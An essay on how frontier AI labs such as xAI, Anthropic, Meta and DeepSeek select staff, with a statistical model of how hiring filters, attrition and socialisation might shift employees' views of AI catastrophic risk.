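# How xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and other AI labs choose their staff, and what it does to views of AI risk

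## The labs compared and the mission screening they are compared with

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Most of these labs are in the United States and China. They employ machine-learning researchers and software engineers, along with people in security, policy, sales and operations. Research and engineering jobs overlap heavily. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, engineers do much of the research and are often first authors on papers, according to its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. The labs compete for staff but differ in whom they look for. xAI has selected for intensity and loyalty, Meta for proven records, DeepSeek for young graduates trained mostly in China, and Anthropic for belief in a mission. It is an open question whether these choices affect what people inside the labs think about the dangers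 of AI.

The answer could matter because few people decide what to train, how to test it and when to release it. The largest labs have several thousand employees, but this group is probably a few hundred people at most. They see a new model's failures before anyone outside does. They can argue for delay, refuse a project or leave for a competitor, and a lab cannot easily replace them. Some have also begun to act together. In July 2026 more than 1,300 frontier-lab employees signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Executives can still ignore their staff, and competition may leave them little choice.

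Catastrophic risk here means the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or comparable harm. Some lab staff have estimated part of this risk. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to do what people intend) at Anthropic. Nolan quotes his personal estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10 percent. That figure covers only extinction, so it can't be used as his estimate of catastrophic risk, which should be at least as high.

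A hiring filter is any test, stated or not, that makes some kinds of people more likely than others to get a job. Interview questions, working hours and pay policies can all be filters. Anthropic, for example, matches employees' donations of equity one for one, up to a quarter of their grant. Whatever the company's reason for offering it, this benefit is worth most to people who already plan to give money away.

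### Four labs

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in March 2023. It became a subsidiary of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026 and now operates as SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence), though most of what outsiders know about its hiring dates from its years as xAI. It had more than 1,200 employees in 2025, but that figure is a poor guide to its current size. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) noted that SpaceX's prospectus put xAI and the social network X in a single AI unit, and the group has since added the coding company Cursor. It has also laid off staff, including around 60 people in one round, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

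Meta Superintelligence Labs is a division of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Superintelligence is a loosely defined term for AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually every domain. Mark Zuckerberg announced the division on 30 June 2025. He moved the company's existing AI research and product teams into it, along with a new lab for the next generation of models (Goldman 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*). Alexandr Wang, formerly head of the data-labelling company Scale AI, took charge. The division had roughly 3,000 people in October 2025, after a round of cuts.

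DeepSeek is a Chinese lab in Hangzhou. Liang Wenfeng, who made his money running the hedge fund High-Flyer, founded it in 2023 and controls it. It appears to be by far the smallest of the four labs. Its main technical papers from around the start of 2025 list about 200 authors each, which roughly indicates the size of its research staff at the time.

Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues in 2021 to start Anthropic, according to Contrary Research, an investor-run research site. The company had roughly 50 employees in its first year, according to Exponent, an interview-coaching firm. By 30 September 2026 it had about 5,300, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Investors, founders and staff own the company, which has applied to go public.

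Anthropic's unusual legal structure gives staff a small formal say in how the company is run. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. The seven founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Other employees will receive stock that lets them vote on a few limited matters. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees acting together could overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

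### Speed, safety and geography

A speed-first lab is one whose leaders put pace of development first when they hire, organise and judge staff. Speed-first and slower labs do not divide neatly by country. xAI, an American lab, is speed-first, while DeepSeek discourages overtime and is unhurried at least in its working hours, despite the reputation of Chinese technology companies for long hours. Researchers who found a difference in attitudes to risk between Western and Chinese labs would still have to work out whether pace, training, law or something else had caused it.

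A safety-branded lab presents reducing AI risk as a main reason it exists, and Anthropic is the clearest case. The label describes how a lab presents itself, so a lab can have it and still move very fast. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's business plan as resting on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their own more capable successors, and notes that the company says it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement of this kind. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made a similar charge. Nolan reports that Coxon said colleagues there understand the risks well and race anyway, because they expect any other winner to behave less responsibly.

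Even Anthropic's branding on AI risk is disputed. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, got the impression from the company's October filing that it wants every investor to know about existential risks to humanity. Mowshowitz, writing about the same document two days later, found only brief mention of them and thought the company was playing the danger down. A prospectus has to satisfy lawyers and attract buyers, so it is weak evidence of staff beliefs either way. How a company chooses its employees is better evidence.

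### What Anthropic asks

Mission screening means choosing candidates partly by whether they share the organisation's stated purpose. Anthropic does it openly. On its careers page, the company tells applicants to put the mission first and calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". It also says that AI could pose unprecedented risks if things go badly and create unprecedented benefits if they go well, and that staff should keep both in mind. Some filtering happens before anyone at the company reads an application, because people who find this outlook silly, or think it a cover for commercial ambition, can apply elsewhere.

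About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning, by the company's own account, and some employees never went to college. Interviewers for technical jobs ask what motivates the candidate. The company wants candidates for policy, operations and business jobs to have a genuine interest in the mission.

The most direct test is a separate culture interview. Software engineers have it after a technical phone screen. University of Kentucky's *Anthropic System Design Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026) places it among four or five final rounds of 45 to 55 minutes each, alongside coding and system design. IGotAnOffer, which sells interview coaching, describes a 45-minute conversation about AI safety, ethical dilemmas and the candidate's own view of the mission. Such guides rely on candidates' recollections and are written to sell something, so the details may be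 wrong. But reporters who spoke to people familiar with the process confirm the main point. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), every candidate goes through the culture interview, which is conducted by an employee whom colleagues have nominated. Interviewers work from suggested questions and can depart from them.

An applicant told Axios that the interviewer had asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero as a result. This question has drawn most of the attention, though others remember a milder version about safety trade-offs that might hurt revenue. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they dealt with it. A writer on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, reported answering honestly that a worthless stock would not make them happy, and had the impression that the interviewer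 disliked the answer. This is one person's impression of one interviewer, and without pass rates for the round, nobody outside the company can tell how much such an answer matters.

The stock question seems to be fairly recent. Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has had a culture interview since its first day, but two former employees told Axios that the interview did not always include this question, and posts on Blind place it in 2025. By August 2026 Dario Amodei had reportedly begun to doubt whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons. Fortune (2026) connected the question to the wealth that a stock-market listing could bring to staff. In the early years, Anthropic was small and unproven, which put off some people who mainly wanted money, because they had safer options. The company needed to ask the question once its shares became valuable and could attract such people.

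### What the screening is for, and what it can measure

Anthropic says on its careers page that it puts the mission first partly because a shared purpose builds trust and lets people act together quickly, without competing goals dividing them. The stock question suggests that the company also wants employees who would accept an expensive decision made for safety, though it has not said so. If leaders wanted to halt a profitable model, employees with most of their wealth in company stock would have a strong reason to resist.

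Neither aim requires staff to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent might still accept the loss because they think even 1 percent is far too high. Someone who puts it at 30 percent might refuse, perhaps because they expect a less careful company to take Anthropic's place. The question tests willingness to give up money. It probably favours people who take the danger seriously, since it would be odd to give up a fortune over a risk one thinks imaginary, but it selects poorly for any particular estimate of that risk.

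The screen also depends on candid answers, which candidates have an incentive not to give. Some pay thousands of dollars for coaching and mock interviews, and Axios cites the founder of one preparation company, who thinks the expense is easily worth it for a salary $200,000 higher. Anthropic used to ban AI tools in applications, partly to get a better sense of applicants' "personal interest", but relaxed that rule in July 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its current guidance, *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*, encourages candidates to prepare with Claude while asking them to be themselves. Now that the stock question is public, a well-prepared candidate can pass it without believing in the mission. The screen may still deter people who would hate to work among believers, but that is a weaker effect than detecting belief.

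Anthropic looks for other qualities too, and one of them could make its staff's views less uniform. Boris Cherny, the engineer behind its coding tool Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that he values people who learn from data and will throw out a brilliant idea when a customer shows them it is wrong. A lab full of such people might hold a range of views and revise them often. Or they might quickly adopt the views of persuasive colleagues and end up agreeing. If Anthropic's staff do turn out to think alike, the culture interview will be only one possible cause, because the company also works on its culture after hiring. Dario Amodei estimates that he spends a third of his time, maybe 40 percent, on it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026).

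### OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has about 4,500 employees. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Its interview guidance lists alignment with that mission among the qualities the company looks for, along with communication skills and openness to feedback. This is a milder form of mission screening, with nothing as pointed as the question about worthless stock. Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", in contrast to Anthropic's. His comparison fits the idea that stricter screening produces more concern, but it is one man's judgement, made as he quit in protest, and the two companies differ in much besides their interviews.

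Safe Superintelligence is at the other extreme. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in 2024 with a safe superintelligence as its only declared goal and product. In early 2025 it had only about 20 employees, few enough for the founders to judge every candidate themselves. Because the company has no other product to work on, anyone who takes a job there has accepted its stated purpose, at least outwardly.

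### The question in testable form

A comparison of the labs should test whether labs with different filters differ in their staff's views of risk, and whether the people inside each lab agree with one another. Suppose every researcher at two labs privately estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040. A gap between the two averages would show that views differ between the labs. The spread of estimates within each lab, compared with the spread among similar researchers elsewhere, would show how much its staff agree. Mission screening might raise the average but leave the spread wide, if it admits people at 5 percent and at 50 percent who would all accept the loss of their shares. A lab that never raises AI risk in interviews could have a narrow spread around a low number, perhaps because its recruits share a background, or because few of them have thought much about it.

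Internal consensus on risk, the degree to which a lab's staff privately hold similar views, also covers what should be done about the danger, and people who agree on the danger can disagree about the response. When Coxon resigned and urged other researchers to call for different conditions, Hubinger publicly confirmed that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill everyone, but he was still leading alignment science at the company when he wrote. Concern may also vary with rank. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that among AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If he is right, a staff survey at a lab that has quickly hired thousands of people could show less concern than its leaders express among themselves. A fair test would question staff privately, ask separately about the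 size of the danger and the right response to it, and record each person's seniority and length of service.

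## How a hiring filter can shift what staff believe about risk

A lab's hiring can change its staff's views on AI risk even if nobody asks candidates about the subject. Interviewers can select for belief directly by asking candidates what they think, as Anthropic's do in its culture interview, and preferring some answers to others. But a lab can also select for another trait that correlates with concern or the lack of it. Suppose people who are happy to work every weekend tend to worry less about AI. A lab that tests only for willingness to work weekends would then end up with a less worried staff, whether or not anyone intended this.

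Staff views can also change after hiring. Attrition alters the mix of staff when some kinds of people leave more often than others. Socialisation changes a person's own views through colleagues, leaders and daily work. The hiring filter affects both, because it determines who a new employee's colleagues will be and how lonely a dissenter is likely to feel.

In 1987, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider combined most of this into his attraction-selection-attrition model. In this model, people seek out organisations that suit them, organisations pick people who fit, and those who fit badly leave, so the members grow more alike over time.

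### Evidence from other workplaces

Researchers have cited Schneider's model far more than they have tested it. *Do the People Make the Place?* (Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 6,000 articles that cited the model and found 321 that based hypotheses on it. Only 77 of these tested any part of the theory, and only one published study directly tested the central claim that the three processes make an organisation's members more alike. According to *Forced Coincidence and Its Boundary in Finite Condition Structures* (Hirota, 2026), the one study that the 2025 review identifies as following homogeneity over time found that variance within firms fell, as the model predicts, in 42.5 percent of cases and rose in 57.5 percent.

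That study may well be *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, in which In-Sue Oh and colleagues measured personality in several waves. Temple University's Fox School of Business (2018), where three of them were professors, summarised the finding as organisations becoming increasingly homogeneous. The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim, that similarity emerged "to varying degrees". It also reports that selection did most to make the members of one organisation alike, while attraction did most to make organisations differ from each other. If the same holds for AI labs, a gap in average concern about AI risk between two labs could come more from their reputations among applicants than from what their interviewers ask.

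*Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988) reports an early experiment in which attraction to an employer sorted people only roughly by personality. Students close to graduating took a personality test that scored them on fourteen needs, then watched recorded interviews with two invented employers, one that rewarded individual effort and one that rewarded collective effort. Each student was offered both jobs and had to accept one. The two groups differed in only one of the fourteen needs, the need for achievement.

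All of this research concerns personality. Beliefs about AI risk might sort people more strongly, because they bear directly on whether a lab's work is worth doing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an example from outside employment. Before an event on the subject at Harvard, the median member of the audience put the chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 40 to 60 percent. The median among 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5 percent. Changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress probably account for some of this gap, but the audience had also chosen to attend, without anyone screening them.

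### The arithmetic of selection

When an organisation selects people on one variable, it also selects indirectly on any other variable correlated with it, as the statistics text *Direct Selection* explains. A standard formula for the size of this effect assumes that the trait the lab selects for and concern about AI risk are both normally distributed and linearly related. The formula measures both in standard deviations from the average applicant.

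Let r be the correlation between the trait and concern. It runs from −1 to 1, and is negative if people with more of the trait tend to be less concerned. The lab hires every applicant whose trait score is above a cut-off, t. Then:

average concern among hires = r × L, where L = φ(t) / (1 − Φ(t))

Φ(t) is the share of applicants below the cut-off, so 1 − Φ(t) is the share the lab hires. φ(t) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. Dividing φ(t) by 1 − Φ(t) gives L, the average trait score of the people hired. Animal breeders call this number selection intensity and use it to predict how much a herd will change if only the best animals reproduce. Groen Kennisnet's *Appendix*, a table simplified from a genetics textbook, gives it as 1.755 when breeders select the top tenth. Each extra standard deviation of the trait comes with r standard deviations of concern on average, so the hires'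 average concern shifts by r times L.

The formula for disagreement is slightly longer. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. Among applicants it is 1, and among hires it becomes:

variance of concern among hires = 1 − r²L(L − t)

This result comes from splitting the variance of concern into two parts. The trait accounts for a share r², and everything else about a person accounts for the remaining 1 − r². Hiring from the top of the trait's range shrinks the trait's part to 1 − L(L − t) of its former size and leaves the other part unchanged.

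Suppose a lab hires the top tenth of applicants, so that t = 1.28 and L = 1.755, and half of all applicants are concerned about AI risk. The correlations used here are invented, since nobody has published the real ones for any lab. We set r to −0.3 for an indirect filter, such as a test of intensity, and to 0.6 for a mission screen, which asks about belief but measures it imperfectly.

| Group | Average concern (standard deviations) | Share concerned | Spread of views (standard deviation) |
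|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Hires, indirect filter (r = −0.3) | −0.53 | about 29% | 0.96 |
| Hires, mission screen (r = 0.6) | +1.05 | about 90% | 0.84 |

The indirect filter reduces the share of concerned people from half of the applicants to fewer than a third of the staff, but the staff disagree with each other nearly as much as the applicants did. If two employees are chosen at random, there is about a 41 percent chance that only one of them is concerned, compared with 50 percent for two applicants. Under the mission screen, the chance is about 18 percent. Even then, staff who agree that the risk is worrying would differ a good deal on how worrying it is.

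Making the indirect filter stricter barely narrows the spread of views. If the lab hired only the top hundredth, L would rise to 2.665 and the concerned share would fall to about 20 percent, but the standard deviation would still be 0.96. L(L − t) never reaches 1, however high the cut-off, so the standard deviation can't fall below the square root of 1 − r². For r = −0.3 this floor is about 0.95, so even a lab that hired one applicant in a million for their intensity would have staff whose views on AI risk vary almost as much as the applicants' do.

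The bell curve is a simplifying assumption that fits some measures badly. The AI researchers whose median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent had a mean estimate of 16.2 percent, which indicates a long tail of much higher estimates. Opinions may also fall into separate groups. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of beliefs, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. If applicants are divided like this, a hiring filter mostly changes the size of each group and leaves the distance between their views unchanged.

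### How strong the correlations might be

Field's survey also allows a rough check on the invented numbers. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems would tend to pursue common sub-goals such as self-preservation, correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. If disagreement with that view counts as concern, a lab that hired the tenth of applicants most familiar with the idea would raise the concerned share from half to about two-thirds, even though the filter appears to test only knowledge.

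Differences between occupations were much larger. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.57 in agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, against 3.57 for people in industry, a gap of well over one and a half standard deviations. Only about ten safety researchers took part, mostly from a single fellowship, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable. But the result suggests that which field a lab recruits from could affect staff views more than which individuals it picks within that field.

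Ordinary background traits seem to predict concern about AI only weakly by comparison. In *Study Report*, Travis M. surveyed 403 people in the United States in October 2025 and tried to predict their overall concern about AI from twelve traits, including age, gender, education, income, politics and self-rated knowledge of AI. Together, the traits explained 8 percent of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28. Even a lab that selected on the best combination of all twelve would therefore have a filter roughly as strong as the indirect one in the example. The survey covered everything from deepfakes to superintelligence, and only ten respondents called themselves experts, so it is a rough guide to the views of machine-learning researchers.

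Anyone who tries to measure these correlations inside a lab will probably underestimate them. *Direct Selection* illustrates the problem with two American college admissions tests, whose scores had a correlation of 0.66 across all the students in a dataset but only 0.43 among those who scored above 1200 on one of the tests. The same thing happens among a lab's staff, because nearly all of them score high on whatever the lab selects for. In the example with r = −0.3, a survey of employees would find a correlation of only about −0.13. A researcher could easily conclude that intensity is unrelated to concern, even though selecting for intensity had already reduced the number of concerned people the lab hired.

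### What happens after hiring

Attrition can shift staff views further after hiring. Suppose that at the lab where 29 percent of staff are concerned, 30 percent of the concerned leave each year, against 10 percent of everyone else, and nobody replaces them. These rates are also invented. Of every 100 employees, about 14 of the 29 who were concerned remain after two years, along with about 58 of the other 71, so the concerned share drops to about 20 percent.

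Even with concerned staff leaving so much faster than their colleagues, their share would take more than eight years to fall below 5 percent, and xAI, one of the younger labs, is less than four years old. New hires slow the decline further. If the lab replaced everyone who left, using the same filter, the concerned share would never fall below about 12 percent. If it doubled in size every year, the share would settle at around 26 percent, only slightly below the share among new hires. Attrition should therefore change staff views most at labs that have stopped growing or that lose staff quickly.

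It is also unclear how far people leave because they don't fit. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* re-examined data on managerial, professional and technical employees and found no relationship between similarity of personality and leaving. Someone who thinks their employer may be endangering the world has a much stronger reason to quit than someone whose personality differs from their colleagues', but may also have a reason to stay if they hope to influence what the lab does. Even a lab that screens for concern about AI risk can lose staff because of that concern, as Anthropic did when Coxon left.

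Socialisation is the only route that can quickly narrow the spread of views without anyone being turned away or leaving. If every employee at the lab with the indirect filter moved a third of the way towards the staff average, the standard deviation would fall from 0.96 to 0.64, well below the 0.84 under the mission screen. The concerned share would drop from 29 to about 21 percent, as people who had been slightly worried adopted the majority view.

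It is unclear whether colleagues influence views of AI risk this much. Field asked participants to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and found only small changes in opinion that could have been due to chance. But a few minutes of reading is weak evidence about the effect of working for years with people one respects, at a company whose success would make one rich. *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations* (Rossetti, 2025) describes how people gravitate to jobs that suit their personalities and how the jobs also change their personalities.

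A single survey of a lab's staff can't show how their views on AI risk came about. If long-serving employees are less concerned than recent recruits, they may have changed their minds, their worried colleagues may have left, or the lab may have hired less worried people in its early years. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to survey the same people when they join and again later, including those who have left.

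An indirect filter can move the average view at a lab a long way without producing agreement. If 29 percent of a lab's staff were concerned about AI risk and everyone spoke freely, a random group of ten would include at least one concerned person about 97 percent of the time. So if a lab doesn't screen for belief and its staff still appear unanimous, the filter is a poor explanation. Staff may have persuaded each other after they joined, or those who disagree may not be saying so.

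## xAI: selecting for intensity and loyalty

xAI is the lab that most looks as if it uses an indirect filter. Elon Musk wants people who work extremely hard and move fast, and by some former employees' accounts he also expects them to do as he wants. Neither quality is an opinion about AI risk.

Intensity means willingness to work extremely hard, and a manager can see it within weeks. Loyalty is harder to define because people are loyal to different things. Someone loyal to a person backs Musk whatever he is building. Someone loyal to a project wants Grok to succeed, and would stay if Musk sold the company. Someone loyal to a decision carries it out once the boss has made it, even after arguing against it, which many companies praise as "disagree and commit".

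A lab that selects for one of these qualities may get little of the others. An engineer who works every weekend because the problem fascinates them has good reason to leave when a rival offers a more interesting one. An old associate of Musk's might follow him from company to company and still go home at six. The people who care most about a project can be the worst at accepting decisions about it, because it pains them to carry out one they think will ruin it.

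The arithmetic of selection allows for the same thing. Suppose intensity has a correlation of 0.5 with loyalty to the project, and loyalty to the project has a correlation of 0.5 with loyalty to Musk. Hard workers could still be less loyal to Musk than average, so hiring for intensity doesn't guarantee loyalty to him. If two correlations in such a chain are a and b, the remaining one can lie anywhere between ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)), which here is from −0.5 to 1. At the bottom of that range, a lab that hired the most intense tenth of its applicants could end up with staff almost nine-tenths of a standard deviation less loyal to Musk than the average applicant. These correlations are invented, and the true ones are probably less counterintuitive.

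The kinds of loyalty also affect views of risk differently. An employee loyal to Musk may adopt his opinion of the dangers, whatever it is. An employee loyal to the project is freer to hold a different opinion and argue for it. An employee loyal to decisions may privately think a release reckless and ship it anyway, which an outsider could easily mistake for agreement.

### From Twitter's ultimatum to xAI's adverts

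Musk's best-known test of intensity came before xAI existed. In November 2022, a few weeks after buying Twitter, he emailed its staff in the middle of the night, calling for "long hours at high intensity", as Prakash reported in *Elon Musk sends middle-of-the-night email* (2022). He wrote that the company would need to be "extremely hardcore" and that "only exceptional performance will constitute a passing grade". Bloomberg's *Musk Tells Staff Accept ‘Hardcore’ Twitter or Leave in Email* (2022) reported that employees had until 5 p.m. New York time the next day to pledge on an online form that they would stay. Anyone who did not would leave with three months' severance.

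Leaving was the default and staying took a deliberate act, so the form was a fairly strong filter, but it is less clear what it selected for. Employees' responses depended on their willingness to promise long hours, which Musk had not yet seen them work, and on their other options. Three months' pay was a much better offer for an engineer with another job waiting than for someone whose visa depended on their employer. Musk could not tell from a completed form whether an employee was eager to stay or unable to leave, or whether they were attached to him or to Twitter.

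Twitter lost roughly 80 percent of its workforce within months of the takeover, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). Musk had already laid off about half the staff before he emailed the ultimatum, so this figure greatly overstates how many people refused it.

By January 2024, the company, renamed X, was hiring for more than 70 jobs. Fortune (2024) described an employer with long hours and few of the usual Silicon Valley comforts, where Musk had sold the espresso machines. Most applicants must have known about the ultimatum by then. X no longer needed a form to remove people who disliked the idea of hardcore work, because they could apply elsewhere.

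xAI started four months after the ultimatum and merged with X in March 2025. Its own adverts are milder than Musk's email. In a 2024 advert, xAI told applicants that work ethic and strong prioritisation skills were important, and that leadership went to those who showed initiative and consistently delivered excellence. The same language recurs in xAI's *Exceptional Software Engineer*, another of its job adverts. In an advert for technical recruiters, xAI asked for people who "operate with intensity". On its careers page, xAI's *Careers*, the company describes "a strong sense of urgency" and prefers staff to work in person. It also promises that "we work hard but avoid burnout", though accounts of the hours there make this hard to believe.

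On its application form, xAI asks software engineers for at least one exceptional product they have built, with a link if it is live. It lists the next steps as an application review, a 15-minute call, a take-home technical project, an on-site technical interview and a team match. The interview coaches at Exponent describe the technical bar as "wider and shallower" than at Anthropic or OpenAI, with practical design problems and a fast coding test. Interviewers follow up with questions about abuse, delays and how to make money from the product, so a candidate may have to think about misuse, but as an engineering problem.

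This process probably selects for intensity, even though nobody asks applicants about it. People who build products in their spare time have more to put on the form, and those with free evenings can do more on a take-home project. None of the published steps measures loyalty to Musk. The closest thing to a loyalty test is the software advert's description of the right candidate: "You believe truth-seeking AI is the most important and challenging problem."

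That line tests for belief, so xAI does some mission screening of its own. It selects for commitment to a project, which a candidate could have while thinking AI either very dangerous or harmless. The test also looks easy to pass. xAI says successful candidates need the right "mindset" but doesn't define it, and it publishes no equivalent of Anthropic's culture interview. A candidate who solved the coding problems and said nothing about truth-seeking AI would probably get through.

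The people who choose xAI's staff could select for loyalty to Musk. In 2024, xAI told applicants that it had no recruiters and that technical staff read every application. It later set up a unit of "talent engineers" who report directly to Musk, according to Entrepreneur's *xAI Is Paying Up to $240,000 a Year for This Job*. They must be "nerdy" engineers who have made things since childhood, and their job is to spot exceptional people early, often in unlikely places, and persuade them to join. By May 2026 Musk was reading the applications himself, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Now Reading All SpaceX Job Applications Himself* (2026).

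Musk has so much say in hiring that his preferences partly determine who gets in, but everything he has asked for in public concerns ability. The claim that xAI selects for loyalty rests mostly on who stayed and who left, which is evidence about attrition and only indirectly about hiring.

### Velocity and the departure of the founders

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026. On 11 February, Musk told a staff meeting, "What matters is velocity and acceleration," according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He added that whoever moves faster will be the leader. This policy clearly puts speed first, which makes sense for a company that is behind, because a lab with a weaker model can still hope to win if it improves faster than its rivals.

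He also divided the company into four areas. One would run the Grok chatbot and its voice features, one would work on coding, and one would develop Imagine, which makes images and video. The last, Macrohard, was to build AI agents that could do the work of entire companies.

Half of xAI's twelve founders had already left, and by the end of March only Musk remained.

| Co-founder | Role at xAI or earlier employer | Left |
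|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | Mid-2024 |
| Christian Szegedy | Formerly at Google | February 2025 |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 |
| Greg Yang | Formerly at Microsoft | January 2026 |
| Tony Wu | Head of the reasoning team | February 2026 |
| Jimmy Ba | Head of research and safety | February 2026 |
| Toby Pohlen | Head of Macrohard | By mid-March 2026 |
| Zihang Dai | Researcher | March 2026 |
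| Guodong Zhang | Head of image generation | March 2026 |
| Manuel Kroiss | Head of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model | March 2026 |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" | March 2026 |

Their publicly known reasons for leaving varied. Nolan (2026) reports in *X-odus* that Kosic moved to OpenAI, Babuschkin started a venture capital firm and Yang left because of his health. Ba resigned amid tensions over demands to improve the models' performance, according to The Next Web. None of these reasons is a dispute about catastrophic risk.

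Ba's case comes closest, because he ran safety as well as research. In his farewell post, quoted in The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026), he predicted that recursive self-improvement loops could "likely go live" within twelve months, and wrote that he wanted "to recalibrate my gradient on the big picture". This could express worry or excitement. He also thanked Musk and promised to remain "a friend of the team", so he seems to have kept some loyalty to the people but not to the project.

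Nordeen left even though few people at the company were closer to Musk, which complicates any simple account in which Musk keeps the people who are loyal to him. He was also the last founder to leave, which would fit the idea that closeness to Musk delays a departure without preventing it, but one case is weak evidence for that.

Musk attributed the departures to a reorganisation, writing that xAI had changed its structure to "improve speed of execution" and that this "unfortunately required parting ways with some people", according to Fortune's *Musk reorgs xAI after X-odus* (2026). eWeek's *Six xAI Co-Founders Exit Amid Grok Controversy, SpaceX Merger* pointed out that he did not specify whether those people had resigned or been dismissed. He also told staff that some people suit the early stage of a company better than the later ones. That is plausible in general, but at xAI it would have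 to be true of all eleven people he started with, after only three years.

### The rebuilding

On 12 March 2026 Musk wrote that xAI was "not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Bloomberg, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). He apologised to the many talented people whom xAI had turned down, some without an interview. He and a colleague were going back through the old applications to look for them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, 2026).

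By apologizing, Musk effectively admitted that the hiring filter had failed by his own standard. It had kept out people he now wanted and let in others he had since parted ways with. He did not explain why the candidates had been rejected. They may have done badly on a coding test that measured the wrong thing, or xAI may have had more good applicants than its small staff could review.

Musk then changed what he looked for in recruits. The founders were established AI researchers from places such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Ba, for example, co-wrote the 2014 paper that introduced Adam, a standard method for adjusting a neural network during training. The Next Web puts the paper's citations at more than 95,000. On 21 May, Musk invited engineers and physicists to send about three bullet points showing exceptional ability, and said they needed no experience in AI. Basenor's *SpaceX Is Hiring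 Engineers for Its AI Division* (2026) quotes the post.

This change could indirectly affect views of risk. Newcomers to AI are less likely to know ideas such as instrumental convergence. In the survey of AI experts, those who knew such ideas were slightly more concerned about risk, so the new recruits might be less concerned than the researchers they replaced. But many physicists have read about AI risk for years, and outsiders have less of their careers invested in AI. We guess, without much confidence, that the change reduced concern.

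Musk also drew on his other companies. According to the recruitment site Zero G Talent, Michael Nicolls, a former vice-president of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite-internet business, had become president of xAI by April. The site also mentions an audit involving SpaceX and Tesla in early March. If Musk does choose people for personal loyalty, it should show in appointments like this, because he had already seen how these managers behaved under him. But he had also seen them get results at his preferred pace, so we can't tell from the appointment which of the two he valued more.

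*Inside the xAI exodus* (QOSHE, 2026) reports that by late April more than 80 people, including founders, had left within a few months. The Information counted more than 50 researchers and engineers on the Grok models, in addition to the founders, who had left since the acquisition through layoffs, firings and resignations. Meta and Thinking Machines, another American AI company, hired some of them. Eighty people would be less than 7 percent of the roughly 1,200 xAI employed in 2025. But if only a few hundred people at a lab decide how to train and release its models, losing dozens of researchers and every founding scientist matters far more than losing 7 percent of staff normally would.

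In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which brought in employees who had chosen to work for a coding-tools start-up and had never gone through xAI's hiring process. Pearl (2026), in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*, summarises a report by The Information that 45 Cursor employees had left since April, when the two companies announced a partnership, although Cursor had hired enough people to grow overall. SpaceX was apparently encouraging those who remained to visit its Silicon Valley headquarters and read *Liftoff*, a book about the desperate early days of the rocket company. This socialisation seems likelier to teach intensity than any particular view of AI, because it focuses on SpaceX's history of hard work against the odds.

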